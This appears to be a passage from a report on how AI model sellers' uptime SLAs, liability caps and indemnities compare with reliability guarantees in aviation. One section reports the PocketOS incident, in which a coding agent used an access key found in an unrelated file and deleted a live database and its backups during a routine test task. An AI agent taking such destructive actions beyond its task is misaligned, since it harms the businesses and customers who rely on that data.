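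Failures were also rare, and 82% of the 305 engines had just one unplanned removal. Among the 56 engines with two or more, the estimated effect was similar but no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. However, a different type of model covering all 763 engines gave a similar result. Rolls-Royce didn't provide cost data, so the study can't show whether the extra reliability was worth the cost.

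Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a contract can improve reliability, and the improvement is large. The evidence covers breakdowns common enough for a seller to count and budget for. A fault that an inspector finds on the ground can lead to an unplanned engine removal, and very few of these faults would have caused a crash.

### The limits that regulators set

An airline can't save money by accepting a higher risk of a crash. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can use it. Its rule on aircraft systems, updated in 2024, requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". Under FAA guidance, that means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

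The figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, large airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could have a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, and the overall accident rate can be much higher.

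A guarantee like IAE's could not enforce such a limit. Midway's four aircraft would fly about 63,000 hours in five years. At the legal limit, the expected number of failures in that time is 0.00006, and at 100 times that rate it would still be only 0.006. The yearly count would almost certainly be zero at either rate, so the guarantee would pay the same credits for a dangerous aircraft as for a safe one.

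Engine shutdowns are frequent enough for regulators to count, and the FAA sets limits on them for long flights over water. A two-engine airliner normally has to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at its speed on one engine. Before it can fly farther away, the manufacturer needs approval for the combination of aircraft and engine. That approval depends partly on the world fleet's shutdown rate over the previous 12 months. Airlines that fly these routes must also carry out a full review if their own shutdown rate exceeds a set level. The table gives both limits in shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and omits some exceptions.

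| Longest permitted diversion | World-fleet rate for design approval | Rate that triggers an airline's review |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The limits fall as the distance grows because a longer diversion gives the second engine more time to fail. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of the two engines stops in a given hour is one in 25,000. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is about 2.4 in a billion for each hour at the farthest point. But a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could cause both to stop on one flight. The FAA therefore restricts when airlines can have the same person do the same work on both engines before these flights.

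IAE promised Midway a rate of 0.020 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, which is also the FAA's current limit for 180-minute approval. IAE would have owed Midway $10,000 for each shutdown above that rate, while a regulator can restrict every aircraft that uses the engine. In 2018, after problems with compressor blades, the FAA cut the longest permitted diversion for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140. Such restrictions can close routes to an airline and make the engine harder to sell, so they probably give the maker a much stronger incentive than any credit in the Midway contract.

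### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

For many mechanical and electrical parts, engineers can measure how often each part fails and calculate how often several would fail together. Software fails when a situation arises that its designers got wrong, not because it wears out, and every copy has the same mistake. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the available ways of measuring software's failure rate and concluded that none could establish a rate as low as aviation requires.

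Direct testing takes too long. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli showed that engineers can't avoid this problem by recording how quickly failures become rarer as they fix faults and extrapolating from the trend. Once a program is very reliable, even the few failures needed to establish the trend take impractically long to appear.

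A third approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were unrelated, two would almost never fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Several versions may still be safer than one, but calculating how much safer requires knowing how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that measuring this would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

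Regulators therefore judge software by how the company developed it, rather than by a measured failure rate. The FAA accepts a standard called DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, the developer has to meet 71 objectives. It must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and show that each condition in a decision can change the result. For many of these objectives, someone other than the author has to check the work.

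This approach has a good safety record, but a buyer can't convert 71 completed objectives into a failure rate for a contract, and an insurer can't calculate a premium from them. The method also assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do and connect each requirement to particular lines of code. They can't do that for a large AI model, which learns its behavior from data.

### The 737 MAX

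This system failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, which was a design fault. False readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The one-in-a-billion limit had not protected them, because Boeing hadn't applied it to this failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it quickly. The protection a numerical limit provides depends on such judgments about which failures it covers.

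Regulators grounded all of the roughly 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA did not lift its order until November 2020. Every airline with the aircraft lost the use of it at the same time, and others didn't receive the ones they had ordered. In July 2019 Boeing estimated that it would owe customers $5.6 billion in "concessions and other considerations", and by the end of the year it raised the estimate to about $8.3 billion. Both figures included price cuts and other benefits as well as cash. Boeing's January 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, which Boeing had already set aside.

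Most of the individual agreements are confidential. Southwest Airlines estimated that the grounding reduced its 2019 operating income by $830 million. That December, it announced a settlement with Boeing for part of its losses and said it would share about $125 million with its employees.

No public contract set these amounts in advance. Aircraft purchase agreements commonly contain remedies for late delivery, including a right to cancel after a long delay, and these strengthened the airlines' position. A confidential contract may have provided more. But Boeing negotiated with each customer separately after the grounding and had to revise its estimate by billions of dollars, which suggests that they had not agreed on amounts beforehand.

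The V2500 guarantees would have been useless in such a case, even if they had covered the whole aircraft. They count events against flight hours or departures, and a grounded aircraft has neither, so the worst possible reliability failure would have led to no recorded shutdowns and no credits. If the airline had paid for maintenance by the flight hour, it would have owed no fees during the grounding, but the engine maker would have lost that income despite having done nothing wrong.

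Boeing had strong reasons to pay anyway. It has one large competitor, its customers buy aircraft for decades, and many of them had more 737 MAXs on order. The grounding and its cause were also public. CrowdStrike's faulty update also hit many customers at once, but the company has kept its settlement offers small and relied on the liability cap in its contract with Delta. The airlines recovered much more from Boeing because they had bargaining power and because Boeing was large enough to survive paying several billion dollars.

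## AI model access: guaranteed uptime and speed, unguaranteed outputs

Several companies that sell access to AI models have copied the cloud companies' SLAs. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model generates a reply on the seller's machines, and the customer pays by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Some sellers also offer higher-priced tiers with faster replies or a better chance of getting a reply when the machines are busy.

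### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon promise

OpenAI's main paid tier is Fast mode, which customers can switch on for a single request. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime SLA for every model in the tier. On GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, Fast mode costs $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, double the standard prices of $8 and $40 listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

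On older models, Fast mode also guarantees speed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI promises more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time, but it lists no speed guarantee for GPT-6 or any later model. OpenAI charged the same 100% premium on GPT-5.6 Sol, at least at the promotional prices of November 2026, so customers who move to a newer model pay the same markup without the speed guarantee. Even the older guarantee is weak. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, customers may receive credits for missed speed targets if they have an "eligible" Enterprise agreement. OpenAI can also move some requests back to standard processing, at the standard price, if Fast mode is performing poorly and a customer's traffic is rising too quickly.

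A rough calculation suggests that most of the Fast mode premium pays for speed rather than reliability. A request with 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out costs 12 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard price and 24 cents in Fast mode. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, an offer for models older than GPT-5.6, puts uptime at 99.5% for ordinary pay-as-you-go use and 99.9% for the paid tier. If the same gap holds for newer models, Fast mode prevents about four failures per 1,000 requests. Those requests cost an extra $120, or $30 for each failure prevented. Preventing a failure is rarely worth that much, especially since the customer can often resend the request.

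OpenAI sells several other speed tiers. A customer who can wait up to eight hours for a reply from GPT-6.2 Astra gets 40% off the standard price. The fastest tier, Ultrafast, costs three times the standard price and will cost six times as of March 2027. A million output tokens from the same model currently cost between $24 and $120, depending on the tier.

Large customers can also buy capacity in advance. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers Enterprise customers a fixed amount of use per minute on one model, available even at peak demand. A reservation of $2 a minute costs $86,400 over a 30-day month, before any discount. A customer that needs the capacity for only eight hours a day pays three times the list price for what it uses. The customer is buying extra capacity as protection, as it would with a second Region at AWS.

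Anthropic used to sell something similar. Customers of its Priority Tier committed to a number of tokens per minute on one version of Claude for between one and twelve months, and their requests went ahead of other customers'. By August 2025 the tier's uptime target was 99.5%, apparently down from 99.9% earlier that year. Anthropic stated no credit for missing the target, so it was an SLO rather than an SLA. Anthropic still offered the tier to new customers for part of 2026, but according to its *Service tiers*, it no longer sells new commitments, and existing ones don't cover many of its recent models. Everyone else gets "best-effort availability".

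Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the usual output speed on some models, with no uptime guarantee. It costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens on Claude Opus 5, double the standard prices listed in *Claude Model Pricing* (2026).

Anthropic's standard contract for businesses, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, also covers its Enterprise plans. It provides the service "as available" and disclaims any promise that it will run without interruption. *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*, an article by the contract consultancy Redress Compliance, reports that the standard enterprise terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic lack a published uptime SLA. A large customer may be able to negotiate one, but such contracts are usually confidential.

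The missing guarantee matters because Claude has been down fairly often. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports availability of about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for the previous 90 days. It reported 99.92% for its separate government service, so better uptime was evidently possible for some customers.

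Google and Amazon promise uptime at no extra charge. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets a monthly uptime target of 99.5% for most of Google's Gemini models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) sets a target of 99.9% for Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, including Anthropic. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the same list price on Bedrock as it did directly from Anthropic, so a customer could get an uptime SLA at no extra cost by buying it through AWS.

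| Offer | Uptime | Speed | Premium over standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Fast mode on the newest models | 99.9% | No guarantee listed | 100% |
| Anthropic, standard access | Best effort | No guarantee | None |
| Anthropic, fast mode | No guarantee listed | Up to 2.5 times as fast, not guaranteed | 100% |
| Google, Gemini | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | Guaranteed on three older models with reserved capacity | None for uptime |
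| Amazon, Bedrock | 99.9% | No guarantee | None |

### How Google and Amazon count downtime

Google's 99.5% uptime figure depends on how it defines valid requests, failures and downtime. A valid request is one that follows the documentation and would normally succeed. It fails if it returns a server error, which is a code in the 500s. A minute counts as downtime if more than 5% of valid requests fail, but only if it is part of a run of at least five such minutes. Google subtracts those minutes from the month's total to calculate the uptime percentage.

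AWS averages Bedrock's error rates over five-minute intervals, as it does for file storage, so every server error lowers the score. The table applies both methods to a 30-day month with steady traffic.

| What happens | Uptime and credit at Google | Uptime and credit at AWS |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of requests fail all month | 100%, no credit | 96%, 25% credit |
| Every request fails for four minutes in each hour | 100%, no credit | 93.3%, 100% credit |
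| 6% of requests fail for four hours | 99.4%, 10% credit | 99.97%, no credit |
| Every request gets a reply, but 5% of the replies are wrong | 100%, no credit | 100%, no credit |

If a customer sends Google a million requests in the first of these months, 40,000 fail and Google still meets its target. The threshold can also help the customer. In the third row, 94% of requests get through, but Google counts the whole minute as lost because errors exceed 5%.

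A wrong reply never counts against either company, because the server sends it with code 200, the web's signal for success, just as it would a correct one. Google's speed guarantee measures only replies with that code, so a wrong answer that arrives quickly helps Google meet its speed target.

That guarantee has other gaps. It covers only three Gemini 2.5 models, and only for customers who have reserved capacity. Gemini 2.5 Pro has to produce 60 tokens per second, but Google compares this target with the median request in each five-minute interval, so almost half the requests could be far slower without a breach. Google starts timing at the first token of the visible answer, which excludes any time the model spends thinking beforehand. Google can also miss the target in 1% of the intervals, or about seven hours a month, before it owes anything.

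Both companies exclude some failures that a customer would notice. Google doesn't count errors caused by its usage limits, or any request in which the model uses Google Search. AWS excludes failures caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". Read literally, this could cover a model that doesn't work at all, though AWS may still choose to give a credit.

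Google has also weakened its guarantees for some models. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* set an uptime target of 99.5% for all the models it covered. The June 30 version lowers the target to 95% for models that Google designates for "shorter availability" and drops their speed guarantee. At 95%, a model can be down for 36 hours a month without a breach, ten times as long as before.

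### Selling a place in the queue

Tiers make sense when a seller sometimes receives more requests than its machines can handle. Mistral, a French AI company, charges 75% more than its standard price for its *Priority Tier*, which puts customers' requests ahead of everyone else's during busy periods. Priority customers also get a 99.5% uptime SLA, while standard customers get none.

The economists Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson set out the theory behind such tiers in *Priority Service* (1987). In their model, a seller that can't serve everyone at once offers a menu of contracts, each with its own price and place in the queue. Customers choose among them according to how much they would lose by going without.

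Suppose a seller has to drop 1% of requests in its ordinary tier and charges an extra cent per request for a tier in which it drops none. A buyer who loses $5 when a request fails expects to lose five cents per request in the ordinary tier, so paying the extra cent leaves it four cents better off. A buyer who loses five cents per failure expects to lose only a twentieth of a cent per request, so the premium would cost 20 times what it saves. Each buyer chooses the tier that suits it, and the seller doesn't need to know what a failure costs either of them.

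Suppose the seller receives a million requests, 100,000 from the first kind of buyer and 900,000 from the second. It still has to drop 10,000, but with tiers it can drop them all from the second group.

| Requests | Dropped at random | Buyers' loss | Dropped with tiers | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 that cost $5 if dropped | 1,000 | $5,000 | 0 | $0 |
| 900,000 that cost five cents if dropped | 9,000 | $450 | 10,000 | $500 |
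| All | 10,000 | $5,450 | 10,000 | $500 |

The tiers cut the total loss by 91% without any new machines. The second group is $50 worse off because it now bears all the failures, but the seller collects $1,000 in premiums. If the seller divided this money equally among all million requests, the second group would receive $900 and everyone would gain. Chao and Wilson proved that, in general, priority service can leave every customer better off than random rationing, provided the seller returns the extra revenue to customers in equal shares.

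AI companies keep the revenue, and a seller without competitors could charge much more than a cent. Once the tiers exist, the ordinary tier drops 1.1% of requests, so staying in it would cost the first kind of buyer about 5.6 cents per request. That buyer would therefore pay a premium of 5.5 cents, even though it lost only five cents per request before the tiers existed. Both groups would then be worse off, and the seller would take more than the whole gain from tiering. *Gainers and Losers in Priority Services* (2023) concludes more generally that priority service sold by a monopoly often harms customers as a group and can harm all of them. Competition between AI companies should limit this, at least for customers who can switch models easily.

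The theory fits AI computing well in other respects. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, notes that priorities are common in industries that need a lot of capital and can't store what they produce. AI providers can't save a chip's unused capacity at night for the morning rush.

Chao and Wilson also pointed out that a seller can run the same system as insurance. Each buyer would choose how much the seller owes it for a dropped request, and pay a higher premium for a larger payment. A seller that owes one buyer $5 and another five cents has a reason to drop the second buyer's request first. Unlike ordinary credits, such a contract would make each failure cost the seller as much as it costs the buyer. None of the four companies' published tiers works this way.

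### Paying for fewer wrong answers

Priority works because the seller can choose which customers bear a shortage. Sellers can't allocate wrong answers this way. If a model miscalculates 1% of refunds, the seller doesn't know which 1% until someone checks them, so it can't direct the mistakes to the customers who would mind least. The expensive tier also usually runs the same model as the cheaper one, so customers who pay more get faster answers with the same error rate. Anthropic, for example, describes its fast mode as bringing "no change to intelligence or capabilities".

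A company that charges more for fewer mistakes has to give the customers who pay more something different, such as a better model. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, and customers who choose it are presumably paying for better answers. But OpenAI states no error rate for either model, so customers have to find out for themselves whether Astra is worth the extra money.

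A company can also let customers pay for more reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort for that model, from "low" to "max", and Anthropic has a similar setting. A model on a higher setting generally writes more tokens. OpenAI charges a single price per output token for each model, so customers pay for extra reasoning by buying more tokens. This is a partial exception to the rule that sellers don't offer paid protection against errors. A hotel could use "low" to answer questions about breakfast and "max" to decide a disputed refund, and the higher setting should make the refund decision more likely to be right.

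But the extra cost comes with no guarantee, and customers can hardly test whether it reduces rare failures. Suppose a reply from GPT-6 Astra takes 1,000 output tokens at the lowest setting and 10,000 at the highest. At $50 per million tokens, the cost rises from 5 cents to 50 cents. If a disastrous mistake costs the customer $50,000, the extra 45 cents is worth paying if it lowers the chance of that mistake by at least nine in a million. By the rule of three, just showing that the failure rate at the highest setting is below nine in a million would take about 333,000 trials without a failure, at a cost of about $167,000 in output tokens alone.

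The way AI companies charge also gives them less incentive to be reliable than payment by the flight hour gives engine makers. Both lose income while their product isn't running, but an AI company earns as much from a wrong answer as from a right one, and it earns twice if the customer notices the mistake and asks again.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

If a wrong answer causes a loss, the standard contracts leave almost all of it with the customer. Suppose a company pays Anthropic $2,000 a month for an agent, and the agent deletes a database that costs $500,000 to rebuild. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the company faces three obstacles to recovering that money.

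Anthropic does not promise that the agent will behave correctly. It provides outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Before using an output, the customer must judge whether it suits the intended purpose and whether a person should review it. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

Suppose the company finds another ground for a claim, such as negligence. The contract excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits, revenue and data, so it could rule out most of the $500,000 however careless Anthropic had been. Liability for the rest is capped at the fees the company paid in the previous 12 months. Those fees were $24,000, less than 5% of the loss.

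OpenAI's terms are similar but slightly more generous. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This would help a customer if, for example, a documented feature didn't work, but not if the model gave an ordinary wrong answer, because the agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs, which OpenAI does not guarantee. OpenAI also excludes indirect losses and caps its liability at 12 months' payments, but neither limit applies to gross negligence or willful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, though they limit liability only as far as the law allows. This difference could matter a great deal after a severe failure. In the CrowdStrike case, Delta's attempt to recover more than the cap depends on showing gross negligence.

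OpenAI has extended the same approach to agents that act for the customer. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated that November, the customer is responsible for what its agents do, including the content they share and the purchases they make on its behalf. The customer must set limits on the agents, supervise them in proportion to the risk, and review their actions. OpenAI tells customers to take payment errors to their bank or payment provider. Supervision gets harder as agents do more without asking, but the customer's responsibility stays the same.

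Customers can't use the uptime SLAs to get around these terms. If Google misses an uptime target, the customer's only remedy is a credit of at most half the month's bill for the affected service.

### The exception for copyright

Anthropic and OpenAI both protect paying business customers against one kind of bad output. If someone sues a customer claiming that the model's output infringes their copyright or other intellectual property, the company will defend the customer and pay what the customer owes as a result. Anthropic also covers claims over the data it used to train the model. Neither company's liability cap applies to these indemnities, and OpenAI promises not to materially weaken its own without the customer's written agreement.

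The customer has to report the claim promptly, cooperate, and let the AI company run the defense. There are also many exclusions:

| The claim arises because the customer... | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| knew, or should have known, that there was infringement | Excluded | Excluded |
| changed the output or combined it with other companies' products | Excluded | Excluded |
| supplied material that it had no right to use | Excluded | Excluded |
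| infringed a trademark by using the output in business | Excluded | Excluded |
| turned off or ignored filters and safety features | Not listed | Excluded |
| used a patented invention that the output described | Excluded | Not listed |

OpenAI also gives no indemnity for test versions of its products or for Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

If a hotel publishes a brochure exactly as a model wrote it and is sued by a travel writer whose book contains the same paragraphs, the indemnity should apply. It would not apply if the hotel had pasted the book into its prompt, or if the dispute were over another chain's trademarked slogan.

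It is less clear whether the indemnity still applies if the customer edits the brochure. Anthropic's exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes, so correcting a few typos shouldn't matter. OpenAI's terms remove the indemnity if the customer has modified the output or used it with another company's product. Read literally, that would exclude much ordinary business use, since most companies edit what a model writes or pass it through other software. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but a customer that relies on the indemnity would be safer settling the point in advance.

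Even with these exclusions, the indemnities show that AI companies can accept financial responsibility for what a model writes. Copyright infringement meets the conditions for pricing a rare failure much better than most errors do. The law defines infringement, and a court or a settlement sets the amount owed. Copyright owners have a strong incentive to look for copies and complain, so nobody else has to monitor the outputs. Much of the risk comes from the AI company's own decisions, such as what to train the model on and how well to filter its outputs, and the exclusions address the risk that comes from the customer.

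They also limit double moral hazard. A hotel can check whether a refund is correct, but it would check less carefully if the seller paid for every wrong one. It can't compare a brochure with all the text that a model learned from, so protecting it against copyright claims does little to make it less careful, provided that it leaves the filters on and doesn't feed in other people's work.

The AI companies have their own reasons to take on these cases. Copyright owners have so far mostly sued the companies that build the models, which did the copying and have far more money than a typical customer, so claims against customers may be rare enough to make the indemnity cheap. An AI company would also want to control the defense of these cases, since a ruling against a customer could hurt the company in its own lawsuits.

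Surprisingly, the companies put no cap on the indemnities, even though a ruling that a popular model's outputs infringe copyright could expose thousands of customers in the same month. Fear of many claims at once therefore can't by itself explain why they refuse to cover other mistakes. The number of claims in an ordinary month probably matters more, because every customer receives some wrong answers, while a copyright claim arises only if the work's owner finds the copy and is willing to sue.

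That requirement also excludes most of the losses a customer is likely to suffer. If the hotel's assistant refunds a guest $900 instead of $90, the hotel loses $810, but the indemnity pays nothing because nobody has sued the hotel.

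## AI failures that no uptime clause covered

An AI company can meet its uptime target while its customers get bad answers or lose their data. In 2025 Anthropic's customers paid for weeks of degraded answers, and in 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS. In an older case about an airline's chatbot, the customer recovered most of the money through a tribunal rather than a contract.

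### Claude's degraded answers

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse while the service stayed up. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first to August 5, when some requests for its Sonnet 4 model began going to servers meant for much longer documents. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines made it worse, and two days later it peaked at 16% of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a long run of bad answers.

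Two more faults followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes dropped the most probable option when Claude was picking its next token. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't investigate until late in the month. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, marks the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault.

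Customers paid the normal price for worse answers and spent time redoing work. Anthropic's account mentions no refunds, and its standard terms required none. Those terms also send disputes to arbitration and rule out class actions, so customers can't combine many small losses into one large claim. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's Bedrock had an uptime SLA, but a garbled answer counts as a success under that SLA.

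If Anthropic had sold Sonnet 4 on Bedrock's terms, with every misrouted request counted as an error, customers might have received a credit. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted from August 5 to the end of the month, uptime for August would be about 99.3%, which earns a 10% credit. A customer who spent $20,000 that month would get $2,000. Anthropic could calculate this afterwards by counting the misrouted requests. But few customers would have thought to ask for a routing guarantee before the failure, and a broader promise of "normal quality" would have been hard to measure. The parties could not define the failure in advance or observe it reliably at the time. Attribution, often the hardest condition to meet for AI, was easy because Anthropic acknowledged that its own infrastructure caused the failure.

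### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it deleted the live database.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access key it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three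 months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. It also quoted a rule in its instructions that prohibited destructive commands the user hadn't requested. As quoted, the rule covers only commands for git, a tool that manages versions of code, so a guarantee with the same wording might not have covered a deleted database.

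The next day, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from emergency backups. It also changed its system to give customers 48 hours to undo this kind of deletion, according to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

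PocketOS and its customers bore the cost of the disruption, and the suppliers' standard terms would have covered little of it:

| Company | What it supplied | What its standard terms offer |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | The Cursor agent | Nothing for damage from code that the agent runs automatically; otherwise at most $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more |
| Anthropic | The model | Probably nothing, since PocketOS used the model through Cursor |
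| Railway | Data hosting | Credits for downtime; nothing for lost data, except in cases such as gross negligence |

The first row follows Anysphere's *Terms of Service* as of September 2026, and the last follows Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* of January 2026. PocketOS may have had different terms. Railway's agreement also makes customers responsible for their own backups and sets an uptime target of 99.5%. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. If all 30 hours counted as downtime, uptime for the month would be 95.8% and Railway would owe a 25% credit, or $125 on a $500 bill. But the credit applies only to downtime caused by defects in Railway's service, and Railway could argue that its service correctly followed a valid command.

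PocketOS apparently had no contractual right to the recovery either. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had lost a volume to the same kind of command on April 13 asked for any surviving copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane had complained publicly and tagged Railway's chief executive, which may explain the different outcome, though the employee may not have known about the emergency backups.

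The deletion was easy to define and notice, but hard to attribute. The agent issued the command. Railway let a single key authorize too many actions. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower keys, while Abdelwahab says that it did but that customers couldn't easily tell which to choose. PocketOS left the key where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Any one supplier guaranteeing against this loss would have had to specify how much of it was that supplier's fault.

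### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travelers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt spent 1,630.36 Canadian dollars on two flights, and Air Canada refused to give a partial refund.

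In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

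The tribunal based this award on general law. Air Canada said its contract with passengers protected it, but never gave the tribunal the relevant pages. The mistake was easy to define because the chatbot contradicted the airline's policy, and Moffatt had a screenshot. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's statements because it considered the chatbot part of the airline's website.

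Observation was the weakest of the four conditions. Air Canada acknowledged the "misleading words" in February 2023, almost three months after Moffatt's conversation. Anyone else who got the same answer would have had to notice the mistake, save proof and pursue the airline. Moffatt's claim took until February 2024 to resolve, and many people would not have kept pursuing $650 for that long.

The tribunal didn't consider whether a supplier should reimburse Air Canada, which gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. If the airline had bought the chatbot on AI companies' current standard terms, it would probably have recovered nothing, because the chatbot was online and the claim wasn't about copyright. A court can make a company pay for its AI system's mistakes without giving the system's developer any reason to prevent them.

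### Why a careful seller should offer a guarantee

Economic theory suggests that some sellers should volunteer to pay for failures like these. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a buyer if nothing goes wrong, and a disaster costs $50,000. A careful seller's agent causes one disaster in 100,000 tasks, and a careless seller's agent causes one in 10,000.

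| Per task | Careful seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| Buyer's expected loss | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Value to the buyer without a guarantee | $9.50 | $5.00 |
| Seller's cost if it pays for disasters | $8.50 | $9.00 |

The careful agent is the better product because it is worth $1.50 more than it costs, while the careless one is worth $1 more. But buyers who can't tell the two apart and think each equally likely will pay at most the average value, $7.25. The careful seller can't cover its costs at that price, so it leaves the market.

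Michael Spence, in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977), and Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), showed how a warranty can solve this problem. If the careful seller promises $50,000 for each disaster, its agent is worth the full $10 to the buyer. The seller can then charge $8.75, make a profit and leave the buyer $1.25 better off. The careless seller would lose money by matching that offer, and without a guarantee it can leave a well-informed buyer at most $1 better off, even if it sells at cost. In Grossman's model, buyers assume the worst about any seller that offers no warranty, so all but the worst sellers offer one.

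By this reasoning, the company with the safest model should advertise a behavioral guarantee, and its rivals should feel pressure to match it. None of the four large providers offers one in its standard terms. One reason may be that they don't know their own failure rates well enough. Anthropic took weeks to confirm that its answers had gotten worse, and a disaster that happens once in 100,000 tasks is much harder to measure. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that the company, while preparing to go public, called its legal risk from agents uncertain. If no seller knows whether it is the safest, buyers can't infer much from a missing guarantee.

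The theory also assumes that the parties can easily verify a failure afterwards and that the buyer doesn't influence whether it happens. The PocketOS case violates the second assumption.

### When both sides can prevent the failure

*Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross, 1985) models a sale in which the seller chooses how well to make the product and the buyer chooses how carefully to use it, but the contract can't specify either choice. Either side would be careless if fully protected from loss, so the best contract usually covers only part of the loss.

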